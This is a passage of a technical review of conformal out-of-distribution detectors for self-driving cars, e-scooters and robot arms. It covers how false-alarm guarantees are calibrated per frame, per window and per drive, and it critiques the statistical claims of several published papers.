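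Vovk's reply is to calibrate separately for each condition. The engineers keep one set of calibration scores for night and another for day, and the car compares each frame only with the set for its condition. The 1% limit then applies to night and day separately, and a night frame no longer gets a low p-value just for being dark. The car needs only the clock and the date to recognise night. Because these don't depend on the camera, the car would not mistake a covered lens at noon for night.

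The main drawback is the amount of data required. Of 2,040 calibration frames in natural proportions, only about 41 would be from night driving. The smallest possible night-time p-value would then be 1/42, or 2.4%, so a detector with a 1% threshold could never flag a night frame. The detector would need at least 99 night frames for calibration, which means collecting about 5,000 frames in total. To know the night-time false-alarm rate as precisely as 2,040 frames allow for driving in general, the engineers would have to collect about 102,000.

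Engineers can reduce these totals by recording more at night, since separate calibration sets don't need to keep the natural proportions of day and night. But the frames should come from different drives, so 99 independent night frames require 99 night drives. If Kaur and colleagues' 13 calibration drives were split as evenly as possible between day and night, one set would have only six drives, and its smallest possible p-value would be 1/7.

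Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the false-alarm rate is inversely proportional to the square root of $n\varepsilon$, so halving the spread takes four times as much data.

The number of drives needed multiplies when conditions are combined. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and three kinds of road make 27 categories. Each category needs its own 99 drives before the detector can flag anything at 1%, for a total of 2,673, including some in rare combinations such as snow on an unlit motorway.

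The choice of categories also determines what the detector treats as normal. If engineers add a category for fog and fill it with foggy frames, the detector will stop raising alarms in ordinary fog, which is right only if the driving network can handle fog. Categories reduce the correlation between frames but don't remove it. Within a night category, for example, frames from a drive on an unlit country road may consistently score higher than frames from a lit city street.

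### The claims that survive

The guarantee still holds for single frames if the calibration frames come from separate drives that represent normal driving and the engineers fixed the scoring network beforehand. A frame picked at random from a new normal drive then has a p-value of ε or less with probability at most ε, averaged over calibration sets and driving conditions. Correlation between new frames does not affect this average, so at 20 frames a second, a 1% level still means an average of at most 720 false alarms an hour.

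A weaker claim about windows also holds. If an alarm requires all ten frames in a window to have p-values of 1% or less, its false-alarm rate is at most 1% per window, because the first frame has such a p-value at most 1% of the time. When the frames are identical, the rate is the same as for one frame, so engineers cannot guarantee a lower rate by requiring more frames unless the correlation is limited. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that correlated frames violate the independence that Fisher's method needs. They instead combine the p-values by a harmonic mean in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, and they too claim a bound per window.

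None of this yields a useful limit on false alarms per drive. A rate of 1% per window allows an average of 720 false alarms among the 72,000 overlapping windows in an hour. The martingale alarms raised far fewer in the braking simulation, but the theory does not guarantee this elsewhere. A manufacturer that wants to promise at most one false alarm in a hundred drives has to calibrate or test on whole drives, and will need hundreds of them.

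## Scoring whole windows, 2022 to 2024

The detectors from Vanderbilt score each frame separately and combine the evidence afterwards, so they can miss a fault that shows only in the sequence. If the camera freezes on an ordinary image, for example, every frame still looks normal. In 2022 Kaur and colleagues proposed CODiT, which gives one score to a whole window of 16 consecutive frames. In 2024 Yang and three colleagues returned to scoring single frames, but used a rule intended for correlated frames to combine the evidence. Three of the four had also worked on CODiT.

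### Playing the video backwards

To train CODiT's network, a program takes a window of normal driving and randomly does one of five things: it reverses the frames, shuffles them, reverses only the second half, drops every second frame so that everything moves at double speed, or leaves the window unchanged. The network, a VAE with filters that span several frames, then estimates the probability of each of the five options. The program's choice serves as the label, so engineers don't have to label anything.

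If the network gives the right change a probability of $q$, the nonconformity score is $-\ln q$. A confident correct prediction with $q = 0.9$ scores 0.11, and a badly wrong one with $q = 0.01$ scores 4.6.

Kaur and colleagues expect higher scores on unfamiliar video because the network has learned only how normal driving looks with and without each change. Scores were much higher for real recordings of skidding cars than for normal driving, whichever change the program made. Weather may not raise scores in the same way, because the network may still recognise a reversed window easily if the lane markings remain visible through thin fog.

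A frozen camera raises the score because reversing or shuffling 16 identical frames changes nothing, so the network has to give the same five probabilities every time. It does best by giving each change 20%, which makes the average score $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. On normal windows, a well-trained network should score close to zero. Kaur and colleagues tested this on simulated drives in which the image froze at a random moment, and both older detectors did poorly.

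A car waiting at a red light causes the same difficulty, since its camera also records nearly identical frames. An ordinary stop can raise a false alarm if the calibration drives include few stops, but including many makes the calibration scores high, and the detector may then miss a camera that has frozen. Kaur and colleagues give no separate results for stationary cars.

### Fisher's method

One change is a weak test, because an unusual window may happen to resemble a normal one after that change. CODiT therefore repeats the test with new random changes and computes a p-value each time. In the recordings of skidding cars, detection improved with more p-values and with more kinds of change. With five p-values per window, the AUROC was between 84.8% and 87.7% with three kinds of change to choose from, and 90.8% with all five.

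CODiT combines the $N$ p-values by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in the early twentieth century. It multiplies them and converts the product $t$ back into a single p-value:

$$F = t\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}, \qquad t = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N.$$

If the $N$ p-values are independent and uniform, $F$ is uniform too, so flagging every window with $F < \varepsilon$ gives a false-alarm rate of $\varepsilon$ per window. Ten p-values of 0.05, for example, give an $F$ of about 0.0000073, or 1 in 136,000.

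The simple mixture martingale also depends only on the product, because

$$M_N = \int_0^1 e^N\, t^{\,e-1}\,de.$$

The exponent $e-1$ is never positive, so $M_N$ rises as $t$ falls. Fisher's value $F$ falls with $t$, since its derivative with respect to $t$ is $(-\ln t)^{N-1}/(N-1)!$, which is never negative. For a fixed $N$, both methods therefore rank any set of windows by strangeness in the same order. Every threshold for $M_N$ corresponds to a threshold for $F$ that flags the same windows, so replacing Fisher's method with the mixture would not change CODiT's AUROC.

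The two methods assign different false-alarm probabilities to the same p-values. Ten p-values of 0.05 raise the mixture to about 2,100, so Ville's inequality limits the probability to about 1 in 2,100, compared with 1 in 136,000 under Fisher's method. Ville's bound is looser because it holds no matter when the test stops, while Fisher's figure is exact only if the number of p-values is fixed in advance.

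### Twenty p-values from thirteen drives

Kaur and colleagues state as a theorem that CODiT's false-alarm rate on a normal window is at most $\varepsilon$, and they again promise "bounded false alarms" in the conference version of May 2023. The theorem covers only a single window, and even for that window the proof requires independent p-values, but CODiT computes all of its p-values from the same 16 frames.

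The p-values also share calibration data. In the weather experiments, Kaur and colleagues had 13 calibration drives, and for each of the 20 p-values the program drew one window at random from each drive. The proof treats the resulting 20 calibration sets as independent, although they all come from the same 13 drives. If those drives were unusually easy for the network, all 20 p-values would tend to be too small.

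No single p-value can be below 1/14, but Fisher's method can combine 20 of them into a much smaller number. If a window scores higher than all 13 calibration windows all 20 times, $F$ is about 1 in 12 million. Thirteen drives are too few to support a claim that strong, because if the scores depended mainly on the drive, a new normal drive would score higher than all 13 about once in 14 times.

Kaur and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on the normal recordings that accompany the skidding-car recordings. With one window from each of 14 calibration drives and five p-values per window, the rate was far below the nominal level. They attributed this to the small number of calibration windows, and a count of the possible p-values supports their explanation. Each p-value is a rank from 1 to 15 divided by 15. At a nominal 5%, Fisher's method flags a window only if the product of its five ranks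 is 80 or less, as it is for 3,932 of the 759,375 possible combinations. Even with independent p-values, the false-alarm rate would therefore be about 0.5%.

They then repeated the check with every window from 34 calibration drives, about 862 in total. This produced the close match between the nominal and average rates, but the detector they tested was no longer the one in the theorem, because each drive contributed about 25 windows and neighbouring windows shared most of their frames. The check suggests that CODiT can be well calibrated on average with enough data, but it doesn't confirm the proof.

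A similar check in the CARLA simulator used about 2,800 overlapping windows from 27 drives. CODiT's average rate was again close to the nominal level. The VAE detector's average rate was always much lower, and the β-VAE detector's rate varied more between the five random splits as the nominal level rose.

### Rain, fog, snow and night

For the weather test, Kaur and colleagues trained CODiT on 20 simulated drives in clear daylight and calibrated it on 13 others. They recorded another 27 clear drives for testing, then used Automold, an image-editing program, to add rain, fog, snow or darkness that gradually increased during each drive. Each weather drive therefore had the same roads and traffic as a clear one, unlike the shifted drives in the Ford test.

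Besides the two older detectors, they tested one that Feng, Ng and Easwaran published in 2021. It calculates the *optical flow*, or how far and in which direction each part of the image moves between frames, and uses a VAE trained on these movements. Its score is the divergence of the VAE's latent variables from their expected distribution. Like CODiT, it responds to the sequence of frames, but it isn't conformal and has no false-alarm guarantee.

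The table gives Kaur and colleagues' AUROC for each detector, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The figure in brackets is the share of weather windows flagged at a fixed threshold.

| Condition | VAE | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 53.56% (0%) | 92.07% (81.00%) | 84.21% (27.63%) | 99.71% (98.57%) |
| Fog | 52.02% (2.30%) | 41.02% (2.75%) | 86.09% (28.01%) | 99.66% (98.05%) |
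| Snow | 53.23% (0%) | 97.52% (99.69%) | 95.91% (78.20%) | 96.67% (86.47%) |
| Night | 50.86% (1.78%) | 95.57% (71.90%) | 75.07% (0.40%) | 98.94% (94.55%) |

CODiT is clearly best in rain, fog and darkness, while the β-VAE is best in snow. In fog, the β-VAE does worse than guessing because foggy windows tended to get lower scores than clear ones. Ramakrishna and colleagues had not tested fog, and their score allowed this failure.

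The optical-flow detector shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to how well an alarm works. At night, it ranked a dark window above a normal one three times out of four, but it flagged only 0.40% of dark windows at the fixed threshold. Many dark windows must have scored higher than typical normal windows but lower than the highest-scoring normal ones, and the alarm threshold has to be set above those.

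That threshold flagged 5% of normal windows according to the text, or 10% according to the table's heading. Even at 5%, a camera running at 20 frames a second would produce 3,600 flagged windows in an hour of normal driving. CODiT's delays averaged less than one and a half windows in every condition, at the same threshold. A usable alarm would need a much stricter threshold and would respond later, but the table doesn't show how much later.

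Artificial weather may also be easier than real weather for CODiT in particular to detect, because its network is trained on the order of frames. If the software places patches of fog independently in each frame, the fog jumps about in a way that real fog does not. The network could react to that flicker and might do worse in real fog. A test with fog generated inside the simulator, or recorded on a road, would settle this.

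Each p-value takes about three milliseconds. Unless the computer processes several changes at once, twenty take 60 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames a second. With five p-values the detector would keep up easily but be less accurate.

### A small collection of remembered images

Yang and colleagues' detector scores each new frame without a VAE. Its nonconformity score is the distance from the frame to the nearest of a few typical training images, which they call memories. The detector stores only these memories because searching all the training images would take too long.

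Their program picks a training image at random, stores it as a memory, and sets aside every image within a chosen distance of it. It repeats this with the remaining images until none are left. It then tries swapping memories for other images and keeps the swaps that bring the training images closer to their nearest memory. In the braking scenario, the program reduced about 2,000 images to 141 memories. This took about ten minutes, whereas training either VAE detector took about three hours.

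They measure distance by *structural similarity*, a formula from 2004 for how alike two images look to a person. It compares small patches at the same position in both images. If the patches have average brightness $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, their similarity is

$$\frac{2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1}{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{12} + c_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2},$$

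where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches have a similarity of 1.

Fog lowers this number. When visibility is 100 metres, a patch showing a car 50 metres away keeps only 22% of its contrast, which reduces the second factor to about 0.42 even if the brightness stays the same. A smooth, foggy image may be easy for a VAE to reconstruct, but it doesn't resemble a stored image of a clear road.

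Yang and colleagues modify the formula so that it obeys the triangle inequality, which lets the program skip many comparisons. If the new frame is 0.1 from one memory, and that memory is 0.5 from a second, the frame must be at least 0.4 from the second. The detector took about 19 milliseconds per frame. It can also show an engineer which pixels differ most from the nearest memory.

### The harmonic mean

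Yang and colleagues compute one p-value per frame and combine the last $N$ by their harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{N}{1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + \cdots + 1/p_N}.$$

Small p-values dominate the result. Five p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 have a harmonic mean of 0.006.

This rule handles nearly identical frames much better than Fisher's method. If six p-values all equal $p$, their harmonic mean is also $p$, so a threshold of 1% flags 1% of normal windows. Fisher's method at a nominal 1% would flag every window with $p$ below about 0.11, or about 11% of normal windows.

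Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that their theorem limits the false-alarm rate to $\varepsilon$ per window without assuming independence, and they cite a 2019 paper by the statistician Daniel Wilson. If the theorem is meant to cover every kind of dependence, it is wrong, because the harmonic mean then needs a correction that grows with the number of p-values. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang showed this in a 2020 paper that Yang and colleagues also cite.

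In a window of six frames, for example, the harmonic mean of the p-values is 1% or less if one p-value is at most 1/600, if two are at most 2/600, if three are at most 3/600, and so on, or if all six are at most 6/600. Each p-value has a 1 in 600 chance of falling between 0 and 1/600, the same chance of falling between 1/600 and 2/600, and so on.

Now suppose the frames never have p-values below 1/600 at the same time. Those cases alone then produce alarms in 6/600, or 1%, of normal windows. Suppose also that p-values between 1/600 and 2/600 always occur in pairs, which adds another 0.5%, and that those in the next interval always occur in threes, which adds 0.33%. Continuing up to six gives a total of

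$$1\% \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac16\right) = 2.45\%,$$

although every p-value is valid by itself. The sum in brackets keeps growing as frames are added, roughly like the logarithm of their number.

Other arrangements are slightly worse. The multiplier that covers them all is the minimum of $(1 + N/y)\ln(1+y)$ over positive $y$, which is 3.8 for six frames, 4.6 for ten and 7.5 for a hundred. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% with six frames therefore requires a threshold of about 0.26% for $H$. Yang and colleagues use Wilson's formula to set a threshold only slightly below 1%, so the false-alarm rate guaranteed under any dependence is close to 4%.

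Consecutive video frames are unlikely to follow such a contrived pattern. Their p-values tend to be small together, almost as if the frames were identical, and for identical frames the harmonic mean needs no correction. In ten random splits of the normal drives, the average false-alarm rate stayed below the nominal level at every level from 1% to 20%. So the error in the theorem probably does little harm in practice, and engineers who want a guarantee can use the stricter threshold.

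### Tests of the memory-based detector

Yang and colleagues reused Cai and Koutsoukos's braking scenario, with a window of six frames and a nominal rate of 1%. They trained on drives with precipitation between 0 and 10 and counted a drive as shifted if precipitation rose above 20. The table gives the AUROC and the number of shifted drives that each detector missed. The β-VAE is Sundar and colleagues' older single-frame detector.

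| Condition | Shifted drives | Memory-based | VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 74 | 97.22%, 0 missed | 89.08%, 0 missed | 48.00%, 74 missed |
| Night | 27 | 97.50%, 0 missed | 96.42%, 0 missed | 97.50%, 0 missed |
| Fog | 27 | 99.70%, 0 missed | 95.54%, 0 missed | 29.09%, 27 missed |
| Snow | 27 | 100.0%, 0 missed | 99.02%, 0 missed | 99.17%, 27 missed |

The β-VAE separated snow from normal driving almost perfectly but missed every snowy drive, so its threshold must have been far too high. Yang and colleagues point out that both older detectors need a threshold chosen on validation data, whereas theirs lets the user set the desired false-alarm rate.

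The memory-based detector raised no false alarms in 26 normal drives, and the VAE raised two. If the test drives were as long as the training drives, which averaged about 120 frames at 20 frames a second, they totaled only about two and a half minutes and contained about 3,000 windows. The nominal rate of 1% would have allowed about 30 flagged windows, and the memory-based detector flagged none. However, zero false alarms in 26 drives is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 11% per drive.

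The detector responded to rain and darkness with an average delay of zero frames. The definition of the shift probably helped in rain, because the training drives had precipitation of at most 10 and the delay was counted only from 20, by which point the images were already unfamiliar. In snow the delay was six frames, or 0.3 seconds, because the detector waits until its window is full. The VAE, which could raise an alarm after one frame, needed only 1.29 frames in snow but 6.41 in fog.

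The VAE's AUROC ranges from 89% to 99% here, but in the CODiT comparison it did hardly better than guessing in all four conditions. One plausible reason for the difference is the scenery. In the braking scenario, the car always approaches an obstacle on a similar road, so a VAE can learn to reproduce normal images closely, and any weather stands out. In more varied driving, its errors on ordinary scenery may be as large as those that weather causes. Whatever the reason, a detector's ranking in one simulated dataset is weak evidence of its ranking in another.

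### Laser scans and crashes

The same method can use *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Yang and colleagues took scans from a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to turn a corner in a corridor. Its steering networks were trained in a simulator without reflections. In the real corridor, some beams bounced off shiny walls and did not return in time, so the scans showed open space where there was a wall, and the car sometimes crashed.

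No one had labeled which scans contained reflections, so Yang and colleagues checked whether an alarm came before each crash. They report false alarms as a share of all alarms, which does not show how often safe runs triggered an alarm. Their percentages fit 56 crashes in 236 runs, although the text gives 55 crashes. That leaves 180 safe runs, and the number of alarms on those runs can be calculated from the published percentages.

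| Detector | Crashes predicted in time, of 56 | Safe runs with an alarm, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-based, 10 scans, 41 memories | 48 | 27 (15%) |
| Memory-based, 10 scans, 24 memories | 51 | 35 (19%) |
| Memory-based, 20 scans, 24 memories | 42 | 10 (6%) |
| VAE | 48 | 173 (96%) |
| β-VAE | 55 | 178 (99%) |

The VAE and β-VAE detectors predicted most crashes only because they raised an alarm on nearly every run. The memory-based detector was much better at distinguishing runs that crashed from safe ones. The longer window cut the alarms on safe runs from 35 to 10, but it gave timely warning of nine fewer crashes. Some alarms on safe runs may have been correct OoD alarms, since a car can encounter reflections and still get round the corner.

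### Merging the windows of a drive

Kaur and colleagues extended CODiT from single windows to drives of any length in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024). They computed Fisher's value for every sliding window and combined the values with a merging function. In simulated driving, they compared the false-alarm guarantees of four functions they considered suitable: the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means, and the Bonferroni method, which uses only the smallest value.

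Overlapping windows depend heavily on each other, so each function needs a multiplier to remain valid. The arithmetic mean needs a multiplier of 2. For example, if two p-values add up to 2% whenever either is below 2%, their mean is exactly 1% in 2% of cases, though a valid p-value would be that low in at most 1% of cases. The geometric mean needs a multiplier of 2.72, the base of natural logarithms. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows.

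The best function depends on how the evidence is spread over the drive. The table shows the corrected result for two invented drives of 100 windows. In the drive with a fog bank, ten windows have a p-value of 0.00005 and the other 90 have 0.5. In the hazy drive, all 100 windows have a p-value of 0.02. The last column gives the number of calibration drives the method needs before it can flag any drive at a 1% level, if each window gets a single p-value computed from one calibration window per drive.

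| Merging function | Multiplier | Fog bank | Faint haze | Calibration drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 100 | 0.005 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Harmonic mean | 7.5 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 745 |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 271 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 199 |

At the 1% level, only the Bonferroni method and the harmonic mean detect the fog bank. The other two means dilute the ten extreme windows with 90 ordinary ones. None of the four methods flags the haze at 1%, but the arithmetic mean would at 5%.

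CODiT appears not to need hundreds of calibration drives, because Fisher's method can produce a value of 1 in 12 million from only 13. But the multipliers correct only for dependence between windows. They work only if each window's value is valid, so any error from dependent p-values within a window carries over to the whole drive.

The multipliers also assume a fixed number of windows and a single decision at the end, when a warning is too late to help the car. Engineers can raise the alarm earlier with the Bonferroni method, as soon as one value is low enough, if they fix the maximum number of windows in advance. Recalculating the means after each new window adds another chance of a false alarm that the multipliers do not cover.

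## Calibrating the alarm over a whole drive, 2021 to 2026

Engineers can limit false alarms over a whole drive without delaying the alarm if they calibrate on drives instead of frames. They run the finished detector on many normal drives, record the highest value its alarm statistic reaches in each, and set the threshold near the top of those values. The limit then holds however similar the frames within a drive are. The method needs far more data, because a ten-minute drive with 12,000 frames counts as a single calibration point.

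### One number per drive

The alarm statistic can be any number the detector updates as it goes, such as the latest score, the martingale over a window or a CUSUM total. Let $S_i$ be its peak in the $i$-th of $n$ normal drives, and sort the peaks so that $S_{(1)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$. For a false-alarm rate of at most $a$ per drive, the threshold is

$$\tau = S_{(m)}, \qquad m = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil.$$

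Capuccini and Pai (2026), in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, prove the bound in a few lines. Let $S$ be the peak of a new normal drive. The alarm sounds at some moment of the drive exactly when $S > \tau$. If the $n+1$ drives are exchangeable, so are their peaks, because the same fixed procedure computes each peak from its drive. Without ties, $S$ is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and it exceeds $S_{(m)}$ in the top $n+1-m$ of them. Therefore

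$$P(\text{any false alarm in the drive}) = \frac{n+1-m}{n+1} \le a.$$

Ties only make alarms rarer. The proof allows any dependence between frames within a drive. If a lorry fills the view for a minute and raises every score, the same thing happens in some of the calibration drives, so their peak scores already include its effect.

The drives still have to be exchangeable. A hundred recordings of one commute in one week do not represent a year of driving in many places. The engineers also have to fix the scoring network and every setting except $\tau$ before they compute the peaks.

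A longer drive also has more chances to reach a high peak. If the calibration drives last at most ten minutes, the guarantee covers only the first ten minutes of a new drive. A half-hour drive made of three independent ten-minute parts would have a false-alarm rate of almost 3% at a threshold meant for 1%.

### Ninety-nine drives

For $a = 1\%$ and $n = 99$, the formula gives $m = 99$, so the threshold is the highest peak in the list. With fewer drives, $m$ is larger than $n$, so no peak in the list can serve as the threshold. With 13 calibration drives, Kaur and colleagues could not guarantee a rate below 1/14 (about 7.1%) per drive.

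A rate of 1% per ten-minute drive is 0.06 false alarms an hour, counting at most one per drive. The frame-by-frame monitor produces 720 an hour at its 1% level. The 99 drives total 16.5 hours, and one false alarm in 100 drives means one every 16.7 hours. The recorded time and the time between false alarms are nearly equal for any number of drives of equal length, so a manufacturer that wants to promise 1,000 hours between false alarms has to record about 1,000 hours of normal driving.

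As with frames, the 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. To be 95% sure that it holds for one particular set requires 299 independent drives, or about 50 hours of driving.

Cai and Koutsoukos could have applied the rule to their braking simulation. Their 108 normal episodes, used only for calibration, would have supported a false alarm rate of 1/109, or 0.9% per episode. But the episodes lasted only seven seconds, so that rate allows nearly five false alarms an hour.

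### Sober rides on an e-scooter

Capuccini and Pai, who work for the scooter-rental company Voi Technology, tested the rule on an e-scooter, using motion-sensor and throttle data instead of camera images to detect drunk riders. Twenty-five people rode round an indoor track sober and at two blood alcohol levels, which gave 45 sober and 96 impaired rides. Once a second, the detector scores the last ten seconds of sensor data and updates a running average of the scores. The alarm sounds when the average exceeds a threshold set from the peaks of at least 43 sober rides, which allows a false-alarm rate of 1/44, or 2.3%, per ride.

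They also tried a martingale on the same scores. One version took its threshold from Ville's inequality, and the other from the peaks of the sober rides.

| Alarm statistic | Threshold | Sober rides with an alarm | Rides detected at 0.08% alcohol | Rides detected at 0.05% | Median time to alarm at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | Ride peaks | 2% | 91% | 50% | 25 s |
| Martingale | Ride peaks | 2% | 65% | 14% | 54 s |
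| Martingale | Ville's inequality | 67% | – | – | – |

With the threshold from Ville's inequality, the martingale raised an alarm on two thirds of the sober rides. The theoretical limit is 2.3% for exchangeable data, but the martingale's overlapping ten-second windows are about as far from exchangeable as video frames. Calibrating on whole rides reduced the false alarms to one ride in 45 without changing the martingale.

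The sample is too small to confirm a rate of 2.3%, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 7%. The experiment also departs slightly from the proof, because the peaks came from scoring models trained on different subsets of riders. These models were trained on both sober and impaired rides, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well detectors that learn only from normal data would perform.

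### Thresholds that change during a drive

A single threshold has to be above the highest normal score, wherever in the drive that score occurs. If scores are normally low at the start and high at the end, the alarm is needlessly insensitive early on. Something like this happened in the 2021 braking simulation, where the relevance-weighted score rose as the car ahead filled more of the image.

*Functional conformal prediction* treats each drive's scores as a curve and lets the threshold follow the usual shape. The engineers split the calibration drives into two groups. From the first they compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a typical spread $w_t$. Each drive $j$ in the second group then gets one number, its largest deviation above the average curve,

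$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_t}{w_t},$$

where $s_{j,t}$ is its score at time $t$. If $k$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ deviations, the threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + k\,w_t$. The proof is the same as before, with $D_j$ in place of the peak. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes one refinement, which drops the most extreme runs from the first group before computing the spread, so that a few outliers do not widen the band.

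Setting the threshold separately at each moment, so that 1% of normal drives exceed it at that moment, lets false alarms accumulate over a whole drive. Over 100 independent moments, 63% of normal drives would exceed the threshold at least once. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a per-moment threshold alongside a functional band and a constant threshold, and notes that the paper's false-alarm guarantee does not cover the per-moment threshold. *Tri-Info* (2026) still calculates its thresholds moment by moment, after stretching every run to the same length.

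A band that varies with time suits a robot that repeats one task, because the robot is usually at the same stage ten seconds into each run. Four minutes into a drive, one car may be on a motorway and another in a car park, so the average curve would be nearly flat and the band would improve little on a constant threshold. On a fixed bus route, engineers could instead vary the threshold with the bus's position, and the proof would still hold.

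### Robot arms in 2026

Most recent tests of run-level calibration involve robot arms handling objects. They show whether the calibration works, but not how well any score responds to fog on a road. The detectors monitor a *policy*, the network that turns camera images into movements, and are meant to catch failed tasks rather than unfamiliar images.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed results in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their network learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change over a short window, given the robot's commands. The score measures how poorly the observed image fits. They calibrated with 19 successful runs for each of four surgical training tasks. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold for each task is the largest of the 19 runs' peak scores.

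With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector raised a false alarm in 2 of 80 successful runs and caught 306 of 320 failures (96%), with a mean delay of 0.98 seconds. With a fixed camera, it raised no false alarms but caught only 46% of the failures. The calibration limited false alarms with both cameras, but detection depended on the camera's view. When the researchers retrained the wrist-camera network from four random starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, close to the nominal level.

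In one test, the researchers drew drops of blood over the images and blurred them, a failure that resembles rain on a windscreen. The wrist-camera detector caught all 40 such runs after 0.07 seconds. It took much longer, 3.4 seconds on average, when a needle or other object started in an unfamiliar place. The detector missed one of the ten runs with a frozen camera.

They also replaced the constant threshold with a functional band. For the wrist camera, false alarms fell from two to none, but detection fell from 95.6% to 87.5%. For the fixed camera, false alarms rose from none to four in 80 runs, and detection rose from 46.2% to 50.6%. Neither kind of threshold was better overall in these results.

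Other studies depart from the rank rule in small ways. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths a two-armed robot's scores and takes each run's peak, but then averages thresholds from 32 random halves of the calibration runs. The rank argument does not cover an average of thresholds, so the paper's stated guarantee is only approximate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction that replaces $n$ with $n+1$, and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual uncorrected rule picks the second-highest peak as the threshold, which a new normal run exceeds 9.5% of the time.

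Exchangeability fails when the robot gets a task that was absent from calibration. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* by holding some tasks back. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing scores 50%. The best of five OoD detectors, which uses the distance to the nearest normal examples, scored 75.8% on familiar tasks but 63.9% on new ones. An unfamiliar but harmless town could have the same effect for a car.

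Detection delays also need to be considered alongside false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that sounds immediately on every run has an excellent detection time but is useless.

Calibration takes very little computing time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports 0.1 milliseconds to compute a threshold from run maxima and 0.7 milliseconds to compute a functional band. A car's manufacturer would do this once, before delivery.

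### Monitoring without an end

A robotaxi may operate all day, so its monitoring has no natural end point. One solution is to reset the alarm statistic every ten minutes and treat each block as a drive. If the calibration blocks represent the whole day's driving, the expected number of false alarms stays at 0.06 an hour even though neighbouring blocks resemble each other, because the expected counts for each block can be summed even when the blocks are dependent. But a reset in the middle of a fog bank discards the evidence collected so far.

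The other solution is a change-detection rule with a proof that covers an endless sequence. A plain martingale is a poor choice because its capital shrinks during normal operation. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated a million normal observations, after which the median capital was $10^{-1720}$. They therefore measure growth since earlier moments instead of the capital itself. If $b_n$ is the factor by which frame $n$ multiplies the capital, the two rules update their statistics by

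$$\gamma_n = b_n \max(\gamma_{n-1}, 1), \qquad \psi_n = b_n(\psi_{n-1} + 1),$$

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold $c$. The first is a conformal version of CUSUM, and $\gamma_n$ is the growth of the capital since its lowest earlier point. The second is the *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule, named after two statisticians of the 1960s, which adds up the growth since every earlier frame.

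The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic $\psi_n$ can be interpreted as the total capital of all the players in a betting game, where a new player joins at every frame with a capital of 1. If the bets are fair, the expected total after $n$ frames is $n$, the amount the players brought in. For the total to reach the alarm threshold $c$, at least $c$ players must have joined on average, so the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ frames. CUSUM takes the largest term instead of the sum, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm earlier than the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) proves that if the Shiryaev–Roberts rule restarts after each alarm, its long-run frequency of false alarms is at most one in $c$ frames.

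At 20 frames a second, $c$ = 1.2 million gives an average of at least 16.7 hours between false alarms, which matches the 99 drives. Individual alarms can still come much earlier. In simulations with $c$ = 1 million, Vovk and colleagues found a mean of 1.125 million observations before an alarm, but half the alarms came before 781,000 observations and a quarter before 320,000, which is 4.4 hours of video.

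Setting these thresholds requires no additional normal drives, because the theory specifies how the p-values are distributed on exchangeable data and a computer can simulate them. According to *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024), simulation can find the threshold for any desired frequency of false alarms. Vovk and colleagues used simulation to find that a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 keeps the probability of a false alarm below 1% over a million observations.

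The saving depends entirely on the frames being exchangeable. Cai and Koutsoukos's CUSUM has nearly the same form, so the theorem would apply to it if each frame's martingale were a fair bet given the earlier frames. With a threshold of 42 on the logarithmic scale, the average time to a false alarm would then be at least $e^{42}$ frames, or almost three billion years. In the braking simulation, the detector raised two false alarms at that threshold in under 13 minutes of normal driving.

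Vovk and colleagues tested their rules on data where the assumption holds before the change. The data switched from white wines to red after 1,000 wines, with each group in random order. The delay in detecting the switch varied mostly with the score. The rules took a median of 27 to 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training example, while CUSUM took 721 with the worst score.

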